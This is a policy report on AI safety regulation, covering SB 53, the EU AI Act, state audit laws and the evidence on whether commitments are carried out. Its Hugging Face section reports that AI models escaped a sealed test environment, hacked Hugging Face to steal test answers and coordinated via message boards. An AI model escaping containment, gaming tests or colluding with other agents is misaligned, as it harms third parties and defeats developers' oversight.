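The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the protections that go with them, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another schedule it chooses.

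The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company omits a required document or produces an inadequate one, makes a misleading statement about risk or compliance, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its framework. Nobody else can sue for these penalties. The law creates no inspectors, so the Attorney General depends on what companies disclose, what outsiders notice and what employees report. The law protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they tell the authorities about a violation or a grave danger to the public.

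SB 53 mainly addresses policy-practice decoupling, where a company adopts a policy but doesn't follow it. A company that skipped a test it had promised under the 2023 White House commitments risked embarrassment, but a company that skips a test promised in its SB 53 framework also risks a fine. The law does much less to control what companies promise, because a framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each subject. A company that promises three weeks of outside testing before every release breaks the law if it once allows only two, while a rival that promises only to consider outside testing can comply without ever doing any. The law therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework modest, which may be why Anthropic wrote a second, thinner document for regulators.

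Legislators considered stronger versions of the bill. The July 2025 version would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no such requirement. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Another California Assembly analysis described the bill's approach as "very light-touch".

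There is a good argument for letting companies write the rules. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) points out that companies have much of the expertise and that a legislature that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work. On this view, SB 53 is a way to gather evidence for later laws. It can do that only if California finds out about the events that matter, and Ziosi concedes that the state still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

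The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for the law's main duties, takes in about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation is less than that, and it is a much smaller share of a day's revenue for the market leaders. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might impose several fines. But if a company delays a release by a week when it risks only one fine, it is probably worried about something else, such as its reputation.

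### Two complaints about OpenAI

In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. This was the first prominent accusation under SB 53. The law lets a court settle the dispute over what OpenAI's framework required, but only if the Attorney General brings a case.

The group's second complaint is easier to check. In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas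 Project counted at least three violations.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its safety work, and the newer document explained how that work fits legal requirements. This defence is reasonable when applied to cyberattack risk, since OpenAI had published a detailed assessment of Astra and rated it Critical. It is weaker for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that as a category, according to the Midas Project.

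OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires it to include the results in the risk summary for each new frontier model. If the framework calls for tiers and the safety report has none, OpenAI seems either to have skipped the assessment or to have left out the result. The complaint remains an allegation that neither a court nor the state has publicly endorsed. If a court agreed with it and counted each release as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

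The Midas Project could make this complaint only because OpenAI had made a specific promise tied to the tiers in its framework.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could hack in a test environment meant to be sealed. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers, Nolan reported. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Its staff later told a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

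SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The state concluded that the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires reports of only four kinds of "critical safety incident", within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The right-hand column compares each kind with what is publicly known about July.

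| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No known harm near that scale |
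| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk | The closest match, but it depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI and how much the escape increased the risk |

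According to the law's opening section, incident reports should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". But the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone is hurt. A company can therefore comply fully while the state learns nothing from near misses. This is means-ends decoupling, in which following a rule doesn't achieve its purpose, and here it results from the law's own definition. In this case the public found out because OpenAI chose to disclose the break-in, though Hugging Face also knew and could have disclosed it.

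Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, citing Politico, that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's text makes the claim about enforcement less certain than the one about disclosure. The Attorney General can fine a developer for not following its framework even if nobody is hurt, and the framework has to cover risks from internal use. If OpenAI's framework promised a level of containment or monitoring that the company didn't provide, the state could have a case. That depends on the framework's exact wording and on records that OpenAI holds.

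### The state sues under older laws

In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the break-in, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

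The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. A likely reason for using them is that they offer stronger remedies. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, while the Attorney General wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). That is far less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, but courts can count violations of consumer law in very large numbers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

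OpenAI has confirmed that its models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the state's other claims remain allegations:

- The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents.
- OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already got out of the test environment.
- OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint attributes this figure to OpenAI's own admission to the Attorney General's office.
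- OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards.
- OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said in a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, which gives some support to OpenAI's point that other labs have the same problem. The reply doesn't address the claim that OpenAI's public assurances were false.

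If the state wins on that claim, a company could face penalties under ordinary consumer law for breaking a safety promise that neither SB 53 nor any other AI law required it to make. That would make voluntary commitments riskier to break and to publish. The case may also produce evidence that researchers can't get any other way, because a court can make OpenAI hand over internal records that show whether staff followed its policies.

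So far the dispute provides little evidence about whether SB 53 made anyone safer. OpenAI's August pause on Astra came before the formal investigation began, and OpenAI did not list SB 53 among its reasons for the pause.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to make developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

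The July break-in would almost certainly have met that definition. The proposal would also put all companies under the same duty for some of what they now decide for themselves, which SB 53 does not do for any kind of test.

OpenAI had its own reasons to ask. It was already doing the monitoring, at what it called "great cost" to its research, and a legal duty would make its competitors do it too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra expense could protect established companies from newcomers, though he also thought the safeguards might be needed. Lawmakers can judge the amendment without settling OpenAI's motives.

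But State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### Europe sets more of the standard

The EU's AI Act goes further than SB 53 because it imposes some duties regardless of what a company's framework says. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets out the details. Signatories must assess the same four dangers as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and define risk tiers for them. So the tiers missing from OpenAI's safety reports probably began as a European demand, and California's law lets a second authority enforce them.

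Even under the Code, each company decides where its tiers begin and how much risk it will accept. But it has to justify those choices to the Commission's AI Office, which can ask for changes.

Most leading Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Mistral signed even though it had never published the framework it promised at Seoul. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, not the chapters on copyright and transparency. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese developer was among the early signatories. Companies that refused to sign still have to obey the Act.

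The Commission had to wait a year before it could enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. A fine that large is enough to affect a decision about a release if the company expects the Commission to act.

The European Commission's first known inquiries concern the same escapes that California is investigating. By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found that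 either company broke the law.

The Code handles incidents like the July break-in better than SB 53 does. A signatory agrees to send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was hurt. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the escapes. Their argument is stronger for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, although California's complaint describes the agents as running on experimental versions. If the exemption covers both models, Europe's rules would, like California's, miss incidents involving models still being tested, despite their broader definition of an incident.

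### New York and Illinois

Two more states have passed laws modelled partly on California's. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A shorter deadline helps only if the law's definition of a critical safety incident covers what happened. Under California's definition, OpenAI would have had nothing to report in July, whether the deadline was 72 hours or 15 days.

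Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, will also require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that it is the first state law to do so. Under SB 53, an outsider who suspects that a company skipped a test has to find a clue in its public documents or wait for an employee to come forward. An auditor with access to internal records could compare the promised test with the one staff carried out, without waiting for an accident to prompt an investigation.

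How much the audits add will depend on what the auditors have to check. If they only compare a company's practice with its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass every year. Researchers found no clear effect on emissions or accidents when chemical companies were required to get certified, which is another reason for modest expectations.

### What happened when researchers counted audits

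These laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, has a longer record. It lets employers use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the software for bias by race and sex within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

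The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 doesn't forbid employers from using a tool that scores lower. Like SB 53, it relies heavily on disclosure.

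In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

Some of the more than 95% of employers that posted no audit may have been within the law, because it applies only to employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person. An employer with no posted audit might not use such software, might use it but have decided that its recruiters give other factors more weight, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders can't tell which from the company's website, because only the employer knows how its recruiters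 make decisions.

The count of 18 employers that posted audits is consistent with very different compliance rates. If all 391 employers used software covered by the law, fewer than 5% posted their audits. If only 20 did, including the 18 that posted audits, 90% complied. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer obeyed or broke the law.

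The audits that employers did post are also hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers that got bad results could have stopped using the tools or decided the law didn't apply to them, and their audits would then be missing from the sample.

SB 53 has a similar weakness. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but outsiders can usually only estimate how many operations a company used. If a company releases a powerful model without a risk summary, they may not be able to tell whether it broke the law or trained the model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. The Midas Project avoided this problem in its September complaint by choosing a company that had published a framework for its new models and comparing that framework with the models' documents.

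A regulator can do better than volunteers if it looks for violations, but New York City mostly waited for complaints. It received only two complaints in the first two years, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). Job applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer is using. When city officials reviewed 32 companies, they found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

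## Do governments carry out the AI rules they sign?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on governments as well as companies. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act in its country, but by June 2026 only nine had named both kinds of authority the Act requires.

The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly and national parliaments don't have to write it into their own law. Enforcement is split between the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most other AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale. It can obtain a company's documentation, data sets and source code, and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A notifying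 authority approves the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale.

### Naming an authority

| Duty of each member state | Deadline | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| List the bodies that protect fundamental rights | 2 November 2024 | All 27 had done so by June 2026 |
| Name a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority | 2 August 2025 | In June 2026, nine had named both, 12 had named one or had plans, and six had named neither |
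| Give the Commission a single point of contact | 2 August 2025 | Eight were on its list in March 2026 |
| Set penalties | 2 August 2025 | No simple public count |
| Provide adequate staff and money | No separate date | No simple public count |

Three months before the deadline, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that at least half of the member states hadn't made clear which authority they would choose. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

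The June 2026 figures come from the Future of Life Institute, which tracks each country. Germany has since passed its law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), which appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt on 28 July, almost a year late. That brings the count to ten if Denmark belongs on the list. The institute counts Denmark because a 2025 law named its authorities. But when the Act's transparency rules began to apply in August 2026, the Danish ministry said it was still working out who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The 2025 law probably covered only some of the Act's rules. A bill from the previous government lapsed when Denmark held an election in March.

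Other counts differ. The Commission's list of eight contact points included three that were still awaiting a final national decision, but it left out Finland, whose law had been in force since January. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counted 72 bodies in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and by September classed only Bulgaria and Iceland as undefined. The paper's database lists lead bodies for Austria, Belgium and Estonia, none of which had appointed an authority as of June. They may have legislated over the summer, or the database may include bodies that governments were expected to appoint. About a sixth of its entries don't rest directly on a primary source such as a law or decree.

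The most likely explanation for the delays is that governments gave the job low priority, and that ministries and regional governments had to agree on how to divide it. Austria, for example, had not appointed a market surveillance authority, but it had put 19 existing bodies on its list of fundamental rights bodies, which created no new enforcement job to divide. General administrative capacity doesn't explain who was late. Cyprus, Malta and Lithuania had named both authorities by June, while France, Sweden and the Netherlands were still working on proposals. When a country joined the EU didn't matter much either. Five of the 13 countries that have joined since 2004 had named both authorities, against four of the 14 older members, and three in each group had named neither. Unclear wording isn't to blame, since the Act gives a date and describes both types of authority.

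### Giving it inspectors

A government can name an authority to enforce the EU AI Act in one sentence of a decree, but this does not by itself add any inspectors. Ireland designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. Hungary appointed its minister for enterprise development, an odd choice because the Act requires the authority to be independent. Spain instead set up a specialised AI agency in 2023, before the Act was law, but in June 2026 it still had only a draft law to complete its system.

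The European Commission's *Article 70* requires "adequate technical, financial and human resources" and a "sufficient number" of permanently available staff. This wording matters because a government can call almost any number sufficient.

Germany published unusually detailed estimates of the staff and money needed. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), a report by parliament's budget committee, estimates that the Federal Network Agency, the main authority, needs 35.2 full-time posts for specialist work and 9.8 for support. Some of the specialists will run a test environment for companies or coordinate other authorities, so fewer than 35 will be inspectors. The committee expected the work to cost about €49 million a year across all levels of government, two-thirds of it at state and local level. It left the details of federal funding to the budget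 negotiations of the coming years, so Germany could have a complete law while many of the posts stay unfilled.

The bill also limited the agency's power over the government itself. The version sent to parliament in March, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), required the agency to get the finance ministry's agreement before acting against a federal tax authority. If the two couldn't agree in time, the ministry would take over the case.

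Member states had to set penalties by the same day they had to name their authorities, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). The Act sets the maximum fines, but a country needs its own law to lay down penalties and empower its authorities to impose them. Without that law, a company has a legal duty but little reason to fear a national fine. The public trackers count authorities rather than inspections or fines, so they can't show how much enforcement there is. There is some activity. Member states compared their experience of market surveillance and banned practices at a meeting in November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

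Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The Commission expects complaints from individuals to be essential to enforcement, so a country with no complaints office loses much of its information about violations. A Danish industry association objected too, because companies can't put off their own compliance until the next parliamentary session.

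The Commission is also short of staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, and that tight staffing and budgets have hampered enforcement. When enforcement began, the Commission said that success would depend on member states having "properly designated and adequately resourced" authorities (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can open an infringement procedure against a country that designates no authority. That would probably make the country designate one, but as with the labour inspectorates in the newer member states, it is harder to take a country to court over weak inspection.

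### Rules postponed to 2027 and 2028

The EU's strictest rules for AI systems cover high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing. Most were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has postponed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese outlet Yicai.

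The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025. Its best argument was that the European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards for showing that a high-risk system is accurate, robust and open to human oversight, as the Act requires. Without them, a careful company might spend heavily on the wrong tests. Many countries also had no authority that could answer companies' questions. Supporters of the delay added that Europe's AI companies were already struggling to compete.

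Opponents of the delay replied that it would make people wait longer for protection from systems that already affect their jobs and loans, and would do nothing for companies that had prepared on time. The delay also rewards governments that are late, because those that named no authority by August 2025 have now seen that the EU may move the next deadline too. The accession research found that conditions work best when governments believe the EU will stick to them.

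The argument about standards is a good reason to delay the rules that depend on them, but it doesn't excuse governments that failed to name an authority, because doing so required no technical standard. The amendments that delayed those rules also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, and gave the AI Office some of the supervision that national authorities would otherwise have done. The AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so a company like OpenAI can't benefit much from a slow national regulator.

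Political opinion may be shifting toward stricter enforcement. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, Axel Voss complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Voss is a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

### Countries that want to join or trade

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein trade inside the EU's single market and in return adopt most of its rules. In June 2026 the AI Act didn't yet apply to them, because they and the EU were still examining how to add it to their agreement. Norway had already chosen its communications authority as coordinator and expected a national law to take effect that summer. Iceland had no comparable structure. Neither country had broken a promise, because the Act didn't bind them yet.

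Countries that hope to join the EU will have to adopt the AI Act by the time they enter, unless they negotiate a transition period. The evidence about these countries is thin and consists mostly of their governments' own plans.

- **Ukraine** published a roadmap in 2023 that put voluntary tools for companies first and a law modelled on the AI Act later.
- **Moldova** signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024. A signature alone doesn't bind a country to a convention, which it must also ratify.
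- **Serbia** issued ethical guidelines for AI in 2023 and adopted a new AI strategy in 2025, while officials worked on a future law.

By mid-2025 none of the three, and none of the other Western Balkan candidates, had a general AI law in force. Their data protection and consumer laws covered some uses of AI, but there was no AI-specific enforcement to measure. One plausible reason is limited capacity, above all in Ukraine, which is at war. Another is that these governments had little incentive to move quickly, because membership is years away for most of them and any that copied the Act early would have copied dates that the EU then changed.

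Trade may have more immediate influence than the prospect of EU membership. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, so a Serbian exporter of AI software has to follow it for EU customers, whatever Serbian law requires. The Act does not require the exporter to do the same for customers in Serbia.

### American agencies and their AI orders

The United States has a better-measured record, because researchers checked government orders requirement by requirement. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2022) searched for public evidence that agencies had met 45 requirements from two executive orders of the first Trump administration and a 2020 law. They could verify fewer than 40% as implemented. One order led to a demand that agencies publish plans for regulating AI in their fields, but 88% of the agencies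 examined had not done so. Nearly half had not published the required inventory of their own AI uses, including some agencies that demonstrably used machine learning.

Agencies may have met some of the other requirements without publishing anything, so the true rate could be higher. That can't be true of the inventories, which agencies had to make public. Lawrence, Cui and Ho mainly blamed weak capacity, such as too little expertise and too few senior officials in charge. Late instructions also contributed. Congress gave the White House budget office 270 days from December 2020 to tell agencies how to manage AI, but the office didn't issue its final guidance until March 2024.

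The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) that 20 of 23 agencies had listed their current and planned uses of AI, about 1,200 in total. But only five of the 20 lists were comprehensive, and the other 15 had gaps or errors.

A year later the auditors reported a much better result. President Biden's October 2023 order had set short deadlines, and *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that agencies had fully met all 13 requirements it examined. Most were tasks for central offices, such as convening a council or planning how to hire AI specialists, which are much easier than testing every risky system in a large department. The two audits don't measure the same thing, but the contrast suggests that agencies can move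 quickly when the task is specific and the White House is monitoring them.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his budget office kept the inventories and the chief AI officers. Together, 11 agencies listed 571 AI uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, according to the auditors' *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). A longer inventory can mean more AI use or better reporting, and it doesn't show whether an agency tested the systems it listed.

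### What became of the summit promises

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU promised to identify AI risks together and build policies to deal with them. The declaration set no deadline or budget for any country, so it is almost impossible to break. One concrete result was an international scientific review of AI safety, which has appeared regularly since.

The safety institutes are the clearest case of implementation. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the summit, and at Seoul in May 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed to link such bodies in a network, which first met that November. The British and American institutes do substantive work, including testing companies' models. Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress initially allowed the American one up to $10 million. In 2025 both governments dropped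 "safety" from their institutes' names, with Britain emphasizing security and the United States emphasizing standards and innovation, but both institutes kept testing models. Britain wanted an institute before it asked other countries to create them, so the summit doesn't fully explain why it set one up.

The 27 governments that agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe risks were supposed to do so in time for the Paris summit. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds, and Britain and the United States didn't sign it. One reason for the failure was that scientists still disagree about how to measure these risks, which made thresholds hard to set. The governments had also agreed only to work on proposals, not to adopt a number. Political will had weakened by the time of the summit too, and the new American administration openly warned against too much regulation.

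Finland and Norway have since led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed. The EU backs the initiative, but the US government opposes international regulation of AI.

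## Which conditions predict that a commitment becomes practice?

A deadline alone is a weak predictor of whether a commitment is carried out. American agencies completed the tasks that auditors checked under President Biden's AI order, which set short deadlines, but most EU members missed the deadline for naming their AI authorities. Research on states and firms suggests six other conditions that might lead people to keep their commitments: a reward or penalty that continues after the commitment is adopted, little disadvantage against rivals, precise wording, the capacity to comply, people with a stake in the rule, and verification.

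The evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others. A condition is rated well supported if statistical studies and case studies broadly agree that it helps. It is rated mixed if the studies disagree, or if only one kind of study supports it. It is rated untested if hardly anyone has measured its effect on practice rather than on adoption.

### What statistical studies of EU law measure

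The largest body of statistical evidence concerns EU directives. In *How Robust Are Compliance Findings?*, Angelova, Dannwolf and König (2012) combined 37 journal articles, 17 based on case studies and 20 on statistics. They sorted the results under 12 arguments about why states comply and counted how many results for each argument pointed in the predicted direction. An argument passed if its share of positive results was too far above half to be put down to luck. Seven out of ten wouldn't be enough, because ten coin tosses produce seven or more heads about one time in six. This method ignores the size of each effect and whether the original study found it statistically significant.

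States comply better when a directive asks for something close to what they already do, and when few parties, regions or other players can block a decision. These two well-researched arguments held up in both kinds of study.

The case studies confirmed their authors' expectations in 57 of 60 tests, compared with 87 of 126 for the statistical studies. A success rate of 95% is suspicious, and Angelova and colleagues advise caution about it. Researchers also kept returning to the same topics. Of the 37 studies, 22 looked at environmental or social policy. (The article puts these fields at 6.4% of all directives, but its own counts, 205 of 1,675, give 12%.)

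A more serious problem is that most of this research is about adoption. More than half the studies examined transposition, the writing of directives into national law, and only one of the 20 statistical studies examined whether anyone applied the rules. Treib (2014), in *Implementing and complying with EU governance outputs*, reviewed the field two years later and also concluded that researchers knew comparatively little about application and enforcement. Zhelyazkova's comparison of 24 directives has since filled part of that gap. Still, anyone who uses these reviews to predict practice is mostly extrapolating from evidence about adoption.

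### Cost and capacity

Low cost is the best-supported condition. The closest equivalent in EU research is how far a directive departs from existing national policy, which 20 of the 37 studies tested. When the gap is small, a government has little to change and usually little to spend. All nine statistical studies examined transposition, the writing of a directive into national law, but seven of the 11 case studies looked at practice.

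Toshkov and his colleagues, who reviewed only case studies, found little support for the argument. Mastenbroek had earlier concluded that a good fit was neither necessary nor sufficient for smooth compliance, though a condition can be a useful predictor without being either.

The evidence on firms is similar. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, which are expensive for chemical companies, but didn't reduce their pollution. Signatories of the 2023 White House commitments did well on promises their customers cared about and badly on costly ones, such as protecting model weights, though some may protect them without saying so.

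There is much less evidence about the effect of cost relative to rivals. A directive binds every EU member state, so EU research can't show what a government would do if its competitors were exempt. For AI, the main evidence is Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to pause, and a company has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors. Low cost is also a flawed guide for outsiders because, as Downs and colleagues pointed out, promises that require little get high compliance without changing much.

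Reviewers disagree about capacity. Treib wrote in 2008 that administrative capability was the only factor that most statistical studies supported. Toshkov's 2010 review linked better compliance to efficient administrations and strong coordination, and worse compliance to corruption and a large number of ministries. But when Angelova and colleagues grouped measures of administrative efficiency into one category, the case studies all supported it, while the statistical studies gave mixed results. They thought there were too few tests to settle the matter. Capacity therefore rates as mixed, though closer to well supported than the other mixed conditions.

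The AI record only weakly supports the idea that developers and governments with more resources are more likely to carry out their commitments. Large developers did better than most smaller ones on the 2023 White House commitments, but they also have more staff to publish evidence. Among governments, Cyprus and Malta named both of their AI authorities before the larger states of France and Sweden did.

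### Penalties, wording and checks

The EU reviews can't separate the effect of penalties from that of checks, because Angelova and colleagues put the Commission's monitoring and enforcement in the same category. Five statistical studies tested that category, with mixed results.

EU accession offers a better test of whether a continuing penalty matters. The new members mostly kept the rules that the Commission could still enforce, while Slovakia and Poland abolished civil service authorities that it couldn't protect. Enforcement may not fully explain the difference, because those authorities also limited the power of the politicians who abolished them, and Romania's anti-corruption scores were high years after the formal penalties expired. Under financial pressure, Hungary gave way on judicial reform but not on asylum. A continuing penalty seems to work when it hurts the people in charge more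 than complying would, which is hard for an outsider to judge in advance. The evidence for this condition is mixed.

Conditions typically interact in this way. Treib wrote that scholars of transposition seem to agree that willingness and capacity both matter, and that the main remaining task is to find out which combinations of factors prevail under which conditions, especially in different policy sectors.

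No AI developer is known to have paid a fine under SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, so the evidence from AI so far concerns threats rather than penalties. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that people at leading AI companies said they were cooperating with a new White House effort, partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The threat of regulation can evidently persuade companies to take part in such efforts, but nobody has shown that it makes them carry out what they agree to.

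No one has tested whether precisely worded commitments are more likely to be carried out. The closest EU research is on complex directives, and all ten statistical studies of those examine transposition into national law, rather than practice. Their measures of complexity included the length of the text, the discretion it leaves to governments and the time it gives them to transpose it. The results were mixed, perhaps because these measures can conflict. A precise directive leaves less discretion but usually takes more words.

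The AI examples don't settle whether precise commitments are more likely to be carried out, either. xAI's exact limit on dishonesty and the EU's exact date for naming authorities made failures easy to see but didn't prevent them. Precision may work better when someone with authority monitors compliance, as the White House did with American agencies.

Evidence that outside verification helps turn commitments into practice is mixed. The best test is the chemical industry's switch to compulsory outside certification, because researchers could study plants before and after it. They found no clear effect on emissions or accidents. But ISO-certified firms in China complied more fully when customers monitored them closely. The results may differ because of what the checkers looked at and what happened to firms that failed. Nobody has yet compared AI developers that undergo outside audits with similar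 developers that don't.

### People with a stake in the rule

Another possible condition is that people who benefit from a rule, or believe in it, can make trouble if others ignore it. EU researchers have studied this mainly by asking whether citizens can go to court and whether interest groups campaign on the issue. Only five of the 37 studies tested these factors. Four were case studies of how states applied the rules, and they supported the argument. Falkner and Treib's research on working time also fits, because the workers who stood to gain were badly organised and many of the rules stayed on paper. Because nearly all the support comes from case studies, this condition also rates as mixed.

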